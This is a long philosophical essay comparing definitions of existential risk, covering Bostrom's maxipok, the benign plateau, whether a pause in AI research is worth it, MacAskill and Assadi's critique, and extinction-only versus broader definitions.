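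Bostrom anticipated this sort of problem. In a remark that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, he says that the concept is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously between the two. With a wide gap between the two, it does not matter where in the gap we draw the line. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to doubt that the gap exists. For example, groups with different values might divide up the resources of space, so the future could contain almost any fraction of the value it might have had. The paper also raises the question of why, once we worry about futures in which people survive, we should care only about drastic losses.

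The question of permanence is easier. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, and survivors could never verify that a loss was permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition needs only the probability of recovery, which people can estimate, even if only roughly, and revise. Greaves brings back some of the difficulty by adding "permanent" to her definition, but she adds it to exclude the sadist, not to require certainty that nobody will ever escape from a dictatorship.

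## How the definition affects choices about technology and priorities

People use the concept of existential risk to decide what to prevent, so it matters in practice whether permanent stagnation counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that "we should not blame civilization or technology for imposing big existential risks", because on his definition a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. On that definition, even if technology is the source of most of the danger, giving it up permanently would not prevent an existential disaster.

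Cremer and Kemp think this leaves humanity with two bad options. We can develop technologies so dangerous that only constant surveillance could keep us alive, or we can stop developing them and suffer a different kind of existential catastrophe. Their main example is Bostrom's later work on inventions that would by default destroy civilisation. He considers "freedom tags", devices with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear, so that officers could spot a dangerous project and send in drones or police. He calls stopping the research "hardly realistic" and thinks it might be "a catastrophe in its own right". Cremer and Kemp call the surveillance his preferred solution, though they admit that some readers see the whole discussion as speculation about a hypothetical case.

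Whether halting research would be a catastrophe depends on what technology is for. The definition of existential risk doesn't affect whether governments could realistically halt it, which is a political question. Cremer and Kemp suspect that claims about what is realistic sometimes conceal a view about what is desirable. Many researchers on existential risk believe that competition will eventually produce any technology that gives its owner a large advantage, so they favour speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, a policy they call differential technological development.

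Cremer and Kemp ask why it should be easier to adjust the speed of many connected technologies around the world than to ban the worst of them. One answer is that a single donor can speed up vaccine research, whereas a ban needs almost everyone to comply. But bans sometimes work. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention then prohibited the hostile use of weather modification and seems to have curtailed further research. This example is limited evidence about AI, because governments may give up a weapon of doubtful value much more readily than a technology that could make them rich.

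Cremer and Kemp also notice that the field is more willing to stop dangerous biology research than AI research. They think this may be because AI, unlike experiments that make viruses more dangerous, is central to the techno-utopian vision. AI's commercial rewards, which make it harder to stop, could also explain the difference.

### The worry that nobody will build advanced AI

Some longtermists have recently used reasoning like Bostrom's to argue that never building advanced AI would be a disaster on the scale of extinction. If AI kills everyone this century, humanity achieves none of its remaining potential. Suppose instead that people are too frightened to build it, and live on Earth for another 100,000 years about as well as they do today, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them. If those years amount to a billionth of humanity's potential, this outcome loses almost as much as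 extinction this century would, compared with a future that achieves half of that potential. A pause in AI research would then be dangerous too, because it would make stagnation more likely.

If eight billion people were alive at a time and each lived a hundred years, 100,000 years would contain eight trillion lives, or a thousand for every person now alive. In the argument, these lives are negligible because futures are measured by their share of the possible value. Anyone who rejects that measure can therefore reject the conclusion.

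Even someone who accepts that measure has to show that humanity cannot reach technological maturity without advanced AI. The usual evidence, that AI could quickly do scientific work that would otherwise take millennia, shows only that AI would be faster. A delay of a few millennia hardly matters to a civilisation that could last for billions of years.

One could also say that AI is necessary by definition, because a civilisation without it would fall well short of the feasible maximum. But Bostrom allows a mature civilisation to leave its capabilities unused, so in principle people could know how to build advanced AI and choose not to. In practice, though, they might be unable to learn how without building it.

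The argument also depends on a pause having a substantial chance of being permanent. If research eventually resumes, the pause has only delayed a technologically mature future, and Bostrom has argued that delay loses very little value.

### How long a delay is worth

People who want humanity to settle other galaxies may still have reason to favor slower technological development. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each century of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10^38 lives, but he concluded that standard utilitarians should try to make technological development safe, even if that slows it down. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

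If the galaxies remain usable for a billion years, or ten million centuries, then at 10^38 lives per century they can support 10^45 lives. One percentage point of that is 10^43 lives. A delay of ten million years, or 100,000 centuries, loses the same number, which agrees with Bostrom's figure. The galaxies should last for several billion years, which is why he can say "more than". Some will also move out of reach during the delay, but at Ord's rate of one part in five billion a year, this would only lower the break-even delay from ten million years to about eight million.

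On the same assumptions, a fifty-year pause in AI research would lose one twenty-millionth of the future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than five millionths of a percentage point. The concept can therefore justify pauses much longer than any that critics of AI have asked for.

The choice between safety and speed is harder on a person-affecting view. People now alive can benefit from mature technology only if it arrives before they die, so someone who cares mainly about them has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the near certainty that they will die of old age. Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should always choose safety when the two conflict, but that a person-affecting utilitarian might not. Total utilitarianism therefore gives stronger reasons to wait than a person-affecting view does, even though critics blame it for a reckless pursuit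 of technology.

A pause in AI development could leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Suppose that nuclear war and other non-AI threats carry a combined existential risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and that advanced AI would eliminate that risk. A fifty-year pause would then add nearly five percentage points of risk, so it would have to reduce the risk from AI by about that much to be worthwhile. This is a serious argument against some pauses, but it does not depend on counting stagnation as a catastrophe, because someone who cared only about extinction would have to make the same calculation.

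### Pauses, bans and renunciation

The objection that Bostrom's definition rules out giving up technology applies very differently to a pause, a reversible ban and permanent renunciation. A pause has an end date. A reversible ban has none, but later generations can lift it, whereas permanent renunciation is never lifted.

Suppose that humanity currently has an 80 per cent chance of reaching a good and technologically mature future, and that stopping some line of research would raise this to 85 per cent, provided that the research eventually resumes. Suppose also that technological maturity is impossible without this research. The table shows the expected value of each policy if a mature future is worth 1 and permanent stagnation, on Bostrom's figures, is worth almost nothing.

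| Policy | Chance that research never resumes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0% | 0.80 |
| Fifty-year pause | 0% | 0.85 |
| Reversible ban | 2% | 0.83 |
| Reversible ban | 10% | 0.77 |
| Permanent renunciation | 100% | Almost 0 |

The ban is better than carrying on as long as the chance that it lasts forever is below about 6 per cent. A defender of Bostrom's definition can therefore support a ban while insisting that the law set a date for reconsidering it. Most of the bans and moratoriums that Cremer and Kemp want the field to consider could include such a date.

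The definition does rule out permanently renouncing any technology that maturity depends on, even an extremely dangerous one. If such a technology had a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, and waiting would never make it safer, building it would give a 1 per cent chance of an okay outcome, while renouncing it for good would give none. Under maxipok we should therefore build it, even if the alternative is a benign plateau. In reality we could usually wait to see whether the danger fell, and under maxipok we should. But if waiting really were useless, most people would think the gamble monstrous, and Cremer and Kemp's complaint would be fully justified.

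Technological maturity does not require every technology. A civilisation could come close to the feasible maximum of productivity without weapons that extend the monsoon. In 2002 Bostrom imagined tiny robots that could destroy the biosphere. He argued that if no treaty controlled them, a country's decision to develop them would itself be an act of aggression, and other countries could infringe its sovereignty to stop it. Cremer and Kemp quote this as a dangerous recommendation, and perhaps it is, but it suggests that Bostrom did not think humanity must build everything it can.

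The line between a reversible ban and permanent renunciation is also less clear than it looks in the table. Parliaments can repeal laws, so a ban would last for ever only if a regime stopped anyone from lifting it or if nobody ever wanted to. Critics of Bostrom would presumably oppose such a regime too. They disagree with him about the second case, in which a free population bans a technology, likes the result and keeps the ban. Greaves's expected-value reading of "potential" does not settle that disagreement in their favour.

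### Saving the world in a way that makes it worse

A different criticism comes from within longtermism. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, agrees that the far future matters enormously but argues that concentrating on existential risk is a poor way to improve it. In its main example, small terrorist groups can make biological weapons capable of killing everyone, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they will do so this century. A strong world government would reduce this chance to zero, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, lowering the value of civilisation at all future times by 5 per cent.

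Suppose extinction is worth 0 and survival without a world government is worth 1. Without the government, humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving, so the expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. With it, humanity is certain to survive but the future is worth only 0.95, so the expected value is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5 per cent loss of value is not drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe and so doesn't count against it.

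MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a formula:

Change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe without and with the action, respectively, and K₀ and K₁ are the corresponding expected values of the future if we do avoid it. The first term gives (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, the benefit of lower existential risk. The second gives 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, the loss from making the surviving future worse. Maxipok includes only the first term.

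Much larger losses could also fall outside the definition. If only a loss of more than half the future's value counts as drastic, someone following maxipok would approve a government that reduced the value by 49 per cent in order to remove the same 1 per cent risk, even though the expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.51. Cremer and Kemp worry that governments will use existential risk to justify emergency powers that never end, and they note that the United States adopted the Patriot Act only 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the world-government example, a well-meaning person could reach a similar result by applying maxipok correctly.

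In the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, one commenter objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false, and that maxipok should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow. This is a fair reply to a single counterexample, since Bostrom never said that the rule always works. But *Beyond Existential Risk* goes further and restates maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the far future, any action close to the best overall must also be nearly as close to the best at reducing existential risk. The same commenter complained that this is much stronger than what Bostrom meant, and that refuting it does not establish a better rule. That complaint has some force, because someone deciding what to work on needs to know how often reducing existential risk conflicts with doing what is best overall.

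Another commenter suggested that countries could agree on maxipok much more easily than on which values should last. The United States, China and Russia, for example, might all promise not to end the world. The argument seems right about extinction, but it is a weaker defence of maxipok as a whole, because the rule also requires countries to agree that a peaceful civilisation with limited technology would be a catastrophe.

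A reader of the newsletter version of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* raised the more basic objection that maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. We may not know whether it is safer to try to stop AI development or to continue in the hope of making AI safe before someone less careful builds it. This is a real difficulty, but it also applies to MacAskill and Assadi's approach, which requires predicting how each choice would affect the quality of the future.

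### Are futures either near-best or near-worthless?

MacAskill and Assadi think maxipok relies on a premise they call Dichotomy. It holds that possible futures fall into two narrow clusters, one of very high value and one close to zero, and that nothing we do could produce a future outside them. If this is true, the only important thing we can do is make the high-value cluster more likely, which is what reducing existential risk means.

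The clusters have to be very narrow. In the world-government example, a fall in value from 1 to 0.95 would still leave a good future, yet it matters five times as much as removing a 1 per cent risk. If our best efforts could reduce existential risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, even a 1 per cent difference in value between two good futures would matter more.

One argument for Dichotomy is that good societies keep improving. Bostrom has mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would in time "asymptote to the optimal track". Perhaps a society wise enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value will go on to achieve 90 per cent, just as a planet's gravity either captures a passing object or lets it go. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator, who might discover what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so that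 they could never change his mind.

Great wealth might make even fairly selfish people behave better. Once someone has every comfort, another galaxy adds little to their own life, so even a weak wish to do good could decide how they use nearly all their wealth. But some people might want galaxies just to own them, or to be richer than everyone else. Others might sincerely spend their wealth on temples to a god who doesn't exist.

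A commenter on the forum replied that people who want to do whatever is right, and not just promote a particular cause, should come to agree as they share evidence. Some theorems about agreement support this, but they assume that people start with the same prior probabilities, and people with different moral upbringings might not.

Another argument for Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit. If the limit is low, nearly every civilisation that survives and avoids serious evils will get close to it, so survival matters most. But the limit would have to be high enough that we are not near it already, or there would be little left to gain from the far future. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that value has a limit of this kind, because how much good we do today might then depend on how many happy aliens already exist. If the limit is low, the benign plateau would also fall outside Bostrom's category,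 since its 10^16 good lives would probably come close to the limit.

The remaining argument is that the best use of resources is far better than nearly all others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If valorium is a thousand times better than the alternatives, a civilisation that makes anything else will be almost worthless compared with one that makes valorium.

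The evidence is mixed on whether the best possible experiences would be far better than the best we know. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi ask whether one would exchange ten years as good as the best moments of one's life for three days of the best possible experience and a neutral existence for the rest. Few people would, which suggests we do not think the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than the best we know. However, human intuitions are a poor guide to what very different minds could feel, and MacAskill and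 Assadi remain agnostic.

Dichotomy could fail even if valorium exists, because groups with different values might divide space among themselves. If the groups that make valorium control 30 per cent of the resources, the future has about 30 per cent of its possible value and falls in neither cluster.

A commenter objected that if there were a vast number of groups, their differences would average out and most futures would have similar value, so the main priority would be avoiding extinction before the division. But averaging removes only differences due to chance. If half the groups rather than a third inherited good values from the society that sent them out, the average would be higher however many groups there were.

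The best reply defends a weaker version of Dichotomy. The commenter who defended maxipok as a rule of thumb suggested that most ways of permanently moving away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we might have had, and so would be existential catastrophes. On this view, the 5 per cent figure in the world-government example is unrealistic. A government that permanently reduced moral diversity might prevent people from ever discovering what is most valuable, and so lose 95 per cent of the future's value. Maxipok would then count against creating it, because doing so would make an existential catastrophe certain.

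This version is more plausible, but it makes maxipok much less useful as a simple guide. People could no longer concentrate on obvious disasters such as plagues and nuclear wars. They would have to examine every lasting decision about institutions and values to see whether it might destroy nine-tenths of the future. This is close to what MacAskill and Assadi want.

### Whether smaller changes last

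One could still argue that only catastrophes make a permanent difference. Empires fall and moral fashions change, so the effects of a better constitution or a fairer treaty might disappear within a few thousand years. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument would not support maxipok even if it were sound. If dictatorships always end eventually, permanent dictatorship is not a risk worth worrying about. We should then pursue the narrower aim of maximising the probability that some civilisation descended from ours survives. AI systems that replaced humanity could be such a civilisation, so preventing them from taking over would no longer be a priority.

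MacAskill and Assadi also think that smaller changes could last. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution for an extremely long time, because it could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare its present goals with the originals. The first division of territory in space could also be permanent, if the distances between stars make a star system much easier to defend than to conquer. A dictator who is secure for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then acquire AI that keeps him in power indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi think values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanently fixed this century as humanity is to go extinct.

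A commenter doubted that AI would be so stable. An AI system that kept learning about the world might reinterpret its original goals, and if it sometimes acted at random, it might eventually make a mistake that let people escape. Nobody has experience of institutions that last for millions of years, so the probabilities are very uncertain. But the case against maxipok does not depend on high probabilities. If the world government in the example had only a one in four chance of lasting, the expected loss would be 1.25 per cent, still more than the 1 per cent gained by preventing extinction.

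MacAskill and Assadi would replace the exclusive focus on existential risk with a broader category of "grand challenges", meaning events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The category includes the legal rights of digital minds and the rules for claiming resources in space. They also suggest delaying some irreversible decisions, for instance by temporarily banning the settlement of other star systems or requiring governments to renew important treaties. Someone who accepts Bostrom's larger numbers can therefore recommend the kind of restraint that critics say the field ignores.

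This proposal answers only part of Cremer and Kemp's objection. It removes the need to decide whether a benign plateau is a catastrophe, because one can instead compare its value with that of the alternatives. But someone who expects 10^52 future lives will still conclude that the plateau would lose almost all of the future's potential value, and that preventing it is among the most important things anyone could do.

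### When almost every future falls short

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) raises a further problem for any definition that compares the future with the best we could achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half that value. They argue that few futures will be mostly great unless people deliberately aim for them.

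A civilisation could be rich, free and contented and still make a serious moral mistake. It might mistreat digital minds without noticing, or give them so many votes that human values disappeared. It might fill the galaxies with blissful minds that have no friends or knowledge, which would be a disaster if friendship and knowledge matter. Or it might insist on friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to severe depression, which can ruin the life of a person who has good health, money and a loving family.

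In one simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average surviving future is worth (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, so the average one has only about 6.5 per cent of its value.

We can use the same model to count the surviving futures that would qualify as existential catastrophes under different definitions. The table compares each future first with the exceptionally good one and then with the average.

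| Loss needed for a catastrophe | Compared with the 99.9th percentile | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 98% of surviving futures | 60% |
| More than 90% | 81% | 32% |
| More than 99% | 38% | 10% |

If the model is even roughly right, a benchmark near the best possible future would classify most futures in which humanity survives as catastrophes, unless the loss required to count as one is very high. Using the average value of possible futures as the benchmark, which is closer to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's approach, reduces this problem considerably. But many futures still fall far below the average, because a few excellent ones raise it.

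The problem is worse if value increases in proportion to the resources we use. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. The common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, would achieve much less. On this view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of that utopia. The utopia must therefore lose more than 99.999 per cent of the available value, which makes it an existential catastrophe even on the strictest threshold proposed in the forum discussions.

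It would be hard to explain to the public why a future in which everyone is happy and free, science advances and the Earth recovers would be one of the worst things that could happen to humanity. Bostrom called the outcomes he wanted "okay", and an ordinary speaker would certainly call this future okay. But if the benchmark is high enough, only a nearly perfect future counts as okay, and following maxipok means aiming for perfection.

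Moorhouse and MacAskill partly avoid the problem by reserving "existential catastrophe" for futures of near-zero value. A future with 5 per cent of the best feasible value would then be disappointing but not catastrophic. This works for the five-factor model but not for someone who thinks value is proportional to resources, because the common-sense utopia itself has close to zero value on that view.

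Comparing futures with the best feasible one, rather than the best physically possible one, is another partial answer. If humanity has less than one chance in 10,000 of ever settling other galaxies, even a future at the 99.99th percentile will not include such settlements, and a smaller civilisation will compare much better with it. The assessment of a happy, modest future would then depend on a forecast about space travel. This is odd, but Bostrom's reliance on what technology could achieve is at least as odd.

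A future can also be very good while falling far short of the best feasible one. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned that describing a future as only a tiny fraction as good as the best feasible one makes it sound barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be worth only a tiny fraction on that scale. This sensible warning about the numbers is also a reason not to call such a future a catastrophe, since the word can give the same impression, which the participant thinks is mistaken.

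It also doesn't follow that we are unlikely to reach a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such a future to a small island, which a ship can reach if the crew navigates well. People might come to agree about what is valuable, or groups with different values might trade so that each gets most of what it wants. Still, in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) expects that if we survive, we will probably get only a small fraction of what was possible.

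That expectation changes priorities considerably. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a near-worthless future, and the futures in which it succeeds average 5 per cent of the best feasible value, the expected value is 4 per cent of that best value. Removing all existential risk would raise it to 5 per cent, while doubling the quality of the surviving futures would raise it to 8 per cent. But doubling the quality of the whole future may be much harder than reducing the risk of a plague. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, concedes that work on improving the future is probably less tractable than work on survival, and claims only that the two have roughly similar priority.

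## Defining the risk as extinction, or splitting the concept

If existential catastrophe meant only human extinction, nobody would have to decide how good the future should be. A civilisation that lived happily on one planet would have survived, however far it fell short of the best feasible future. Some people in the field already use the term this way. Torres noticed in 2015 that the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". Bostrom himself wrote in 2002 of risks in which "humankind as a whole is imperiled".

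An extinction-based definition is descriptive. People with very different ideals can agree about whether anyone is left alive, so they can estimate the probability of extinction without agreeing on what the future is for. Although surveys show less agreement than one might expect, most moral views also oppose extinction, for different reasons. For example, Cremer and Kemp cite Johann Frick's view that humanity is valuable as an end in itself, which gives us a reason to preserve it but not to maximize the number of people. Someone with this view could wholeheartedly oppose extinction and still be content with a benign plateau.

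### What the public hears

The word "existential" also makes many people think of extinction. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years includes unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, which leave survivors. Cremer and Kemp say that the media repeatedly report his figure as the chance of extinction. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), which Steven Stern of Bond University wrote for The Conversation, does this in its headline, though the text correctly gives the figure as the chance of "existential catastrophe".

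Raines's *How to avoid extinction* (2020) similarly described Ord's book as a calculation of "humanity's survival chances", though people could survive a permanent dystopia. Other reports were more precise. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) kept the phrase "existential catastrophe" and explained that Ord also feared a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. But the mistake is easy to make. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* lists the difference between existential catastrophe and extinction among distinctions that people often overlook, and Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that extinction is the "most graspable" form.

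The error could be large. If a third of Ord's one-in-six risk came from catastrophes with survivors, the chance of extinction would be one in nine.

Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is a misleading word for disasters in which nobody ceases to exist, but she thinks it would at most justify renaming the broader concept, which would still need a definition. That seems right. The misreporting gives researchers a good reason to say "extinction" when they mean extinction, but it does not show that extinction is the only thing worth estimating.

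### When extinction counts as premature

The simplest definition Greaves considers equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. She rejects it partly because humanity will eventually die out whatever it does, which is also why Bostrom wrote of "premature" extinction.

But "premature" needs a standard of comparison. If extinction is premature whenever humanity could have lasted longer, then the benign plateau ends in premature extinction, because its people die with the Earth. The plateau would then still be an existential catastrophe, even though the definition was meant to exclude it.

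Ord thinks the end would come sooner. He writes that giving up further technology would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks". Cremer and Kemp reply that they have seen no convincing analysis to support this, and that people could develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing every dangerous technology. This is a reasonable answer, but such defences would only postpone the end until the Earth became uninhabitable.

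The easiest solution is to set a cutoff. If "premature" means within the next million years, the definition covers a nuclear war or an engineered disease that kills everyone this century, but not a plateau that lasts a billion years. The cutoff is arbitrary, since extinction just after it would be no better than extinction just before it, but this matters little in practice because estimates such as Ord's cover only the next century.

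### Who has to survive

*Homo sapiens* could also disappear without anything going wrong, if our lineage continued as a new species. Beard and Torres describe a novel by Olaf Stapledon that follows human evolution over two billion years. At one point the world's population falls to 35, and a new species later descends from the survivors.

Torres imagines a gentler case, in which natural selection turns us into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, over millions of years. Its members are wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. They learn how to build technologies that could destroy the universe, and how to ensure that nobody ever uses them. If the extinction of *Homo sapiens* is an existential catastrophe, then our evolving into this species is one too, even if nobody dies early. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

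Greaves therefore replaces "the human species" with "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She does not require this life to remain on Earth, because people who moved to good homes on other planets would not be lost. She would still count our extinction as an existential catastrophe if aliens existed elsewhere, because she is interested in how much value it would destroy, not in what proportion of the universe's value that would be. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum post, points out, however, that our extinction might be less bad if aliens later made good use of our part of the universe.

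The broader wording is less descriptive than it looks. Torres asks whether intelligent life would have died out if a volcanic winter killed every human being but spared the chimpanzees. The obvious reason to say yes is that chimpanzees are unlikely to build a civilisation, but this appeals to their potential, which an extinction-only definition was supposed to do without. Greaves's own example of machines that have no experiences raises a similar difficulty. She thinks it need not be a catastrophe if such machines replaced humanity and then created large numbers of happy beings. But her wording seems to count this as a catastrophe, because sentient life from Earth would have died out in the meantime.

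Allowing for successors in the definition raises the problem of successors that destroy humanity. In another of Torres's stories, someone uploads a religious extremist's mind to a supercomputer, where it runs far faster than a biological brain. It makes many copies of itself, which improve themselves until they are vastly more intelligent than humans. They keep the extremist's beliefs and destroy humanity because of them, then settle the cosmos and "generally live happily ever after". Because intelligent and sentient life from Earth has survived and flourished, Greaves's extinction-only wording does not count this as an existential catastrophe, and Torres argues that Bostrom's definition does not either. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction.

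Bostrom's 2013 wording allows a partial reply, because it refers to "desirable" development and one can deny that a civilisation of murderous zealots is desirable. But in Torres's story the zealots live happily, and a total utilitarian would have to count their happiness like anyone else's. If there were enough zealots, their happiness would outweigh the deaths of everyone now alive.

A definition that refers to *Homo sapiens* correctly counts the massacre but wrongly counts the peaceful change of species as well. Bostrom's definition correctly excludes the peaceful change but wrongly excludes the massacre too. Torres's own definition, which refers to populations we care about, gives the right result in both stories only if we care about *Gedanken experimentus* and do not want the extremist's copies to replace us.

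One could avoid this dependence on sympathy by counting an event as a catastrophe if it either kills everyone alive or leaves no intelligent and sentient successors. Gradual evolution does neither. The extremist's copies kill everyone alive, and a disease that made everybody sterile would leave no successors. This definition still doesn't cover disasters that people survive.

### Disasters that leave survivors

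Greaves thinks defining existential risk as extinction alone is too narrow, mainly because it leaves out all three of her examples: permanent collapse, permanent tyranny and a climate that can support far fewer people.

Bostrom's smaller population figures can make the climate example precise. Suppose the Earth could have supported a billion people at a time for a billion years, but can now support only ten million. There would then be 10^14 future lives instead of 10^16. The loss of 9.9 × 10^15 lives is more than a million times the present population, yet humanity dies out no sooner than it otherwise would. A total utilitarian would regard this as 99 per cent as bad as extinction. On a person-affecting view, the smaller number of future people is not in itself a loss, so how bad this case is depends on one's ethics, much as it does for the benign plateau.

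Permanent tyranny is different because its victims exist and are miserable. As Greaves notes, even people who do not mind extinction would probably regard a totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. So if we want to define existential catastrophe by what most moral views oppose, permanent tyranny is at least as good a candidate as extinction.

Leaving tyranny out could also make a dangerous policy look safe. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 10 per cent and the chance of permanent tyranny is 2 per cent. A worldwide surveillance system would cut the first to 5 per cent but raise the second to 9 per cent. Someone who wanted only to minimise the chance of extinction should support the system. Someone following maxipok should oppose it, because the total chance of existential catastrophe would rise from 12 to 14 per cent.

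Bostrom's broader concept at least counts the risk of permanent tyranny against the emergency powers that Cremer and Kemp fear. A supporter of the narrower definition can reply that people can care about tyranny without calling it an existential catastrophe. This reply works only if existential risk loses the special priority that Bostrom gives it.

Torres argued that extinction and permanent tyranny should stay under one name because a repressive world regime could prevent future lives worth living as effectively as everyone's death. Humanity also could not learn from either disaster and do better next time.

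The point about learning applies to any permanent state, including a benign plateau, but the point about lives worth living does not apply to the plateau because people there have good lives. This second point therefore suggests a definition that Torres did not propose, under which an existential catastrophe permanently prevents nearly all future lives worth living that would otherwise have been likely. Extinction would qualify, and so would a tyranny that made almost everyone's life miserable. We would still need a view about which lives are worth living, but that is much less demanding than knowing how good the best feasible future would be.

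Torres later compared five definitions and tentatively concluded that the right one depends on the audience. Torres favoured "risks of human extinction or civilizational collapse" for the public, but thought a significant loss of expected value might be best for establishing the field as a legitimate area of research. The public definition is easy to understand, but it includes collapses from which people recover and leaves out a stable tyranny that doesn't involve collapse. Using different definitions for different audiences would also risk repeating the misreporting that followed Ord's estimate. A researcher could publish a probability that included the benign plateau, and a reader would mistake it for the probability that civilisation will end.

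### Four inquiries in place of one

Cremer and Kemp think that the main mistake is to study the ethics of the future and the probability of disaster under one heading. They want researchers to consider separating four inquiries:

- Extinction ethics asks whether human extinction would be good or bad, and why.
- Existential ethics asks what different forms of society are worth, both today and in the distant future.
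- The study of catastrophic risks asks how likely global catastrophes are and what contributes to them.
- The study of extinction risks asks what makes human extinction more likely, including catastrophes that do not kill everyone directly.

Epidemiologists could estimate the chance that an engineered disease kills a tenth of the world's population, one common threshold for a global catastrophe. Others could estimate the chance that the survivors would then die out. Neither group would need to know whether extinction matters because of the deaths it involves or because of the people who would never be born. Philosophers could debate that question, and what sort of society the survivors should try to rebuild, without delaying the estimates.

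Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to ask how much a process adds to the chance of extinction, instead of asking "Is this an existential risk?", which they call naive. Suppose climate change could not kill everyone by itself, but raised the chance of extinction from 1 to 1.2 per cent by causing famine and war. A researcher who looked only for hazards that could kill everyone by themselves would leave it out, though it accounts for a sixth of the total risk. This is good advice, but researchers can follow it without separating the four inquiries. Ord already uses "risk factor" for things that make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one, although Cremer and Kemp complain that he gives risk factors lower priority.

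Existential ethics could include the judgment that a permanent tyranny would be terrible, but none of the scheme's four inquiries clearly covers how likely one is. A regime might take over the world with little bloodshed, so it might not count as a catastrophe under a threshold based on deaths, and it might never lead to extinction. The obvious fix is to add a fifth inquiry into the risk of lasting dystopia. Its researchers would need to know what counts as a dystopia before they could estimate that risk, so ethics could not be kept entirely separate from the study of risk.

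Cremer and Kemp partly anticipate this. They suggest that existential ethics should begin by specifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject, because this may be easier than agreeing on humanity's potential. They made this suggestion in a footnote in the 2021 version of their paper and moved it into the main text in the 2024 version. It seems a sensible place to start, since people who disagree about the ideal society can still agree that nobody should live in fear of torture.

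There is less agreement about comfortable dystopias. In *Brave New World*, people are content because the state has conditioned and drugged them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might approve of such a world, while someone who values freedom or knowledge would find it appalling. Ord warns of "desired dystopias", in which ideology or manipulation has corrupted people's choices, and one of his examples is a decision to "completely renounce further technological progress". If a society's contentment with its technology could be evidence of corrupted judgement, a benign plateau might count as a dystopia. Cremer and Kemp's test avoids this problem only if it sets aside cases on which the major theories disagree.

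### Separate names for extinction and stagnation

A less ambitious proposal, from an online forum, would keep the scope of Bostrom's definition but divide it into "extinction risks" and "stagnation risks". The proposer argues that most moral views give priority to preventing extinction, while the case for preventing stagnation depends mainly on the view that we should create as many happy people as possible. Putting both under one name may therefore make the case for preventing extinction look weaker than it is. Torres's Truthdig article, for example, dismisses existential risk in the canonical sense because of the utopia attached to it.

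Someone replied that people worry more about flawed realisation than about stagnation. The proposer agreed that "stagnation" was a poor name for everything other than extinction, and then suggested the names extinction, collapse, flawed realisation and plateauing. On this account, many more moral theories would support preventing extinction and collapse than preventing the other two. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* also separates extinction from what it calls "failed continuation", and notes that whether a scenario counts as an existential catastrophe depends on one's moral theory.

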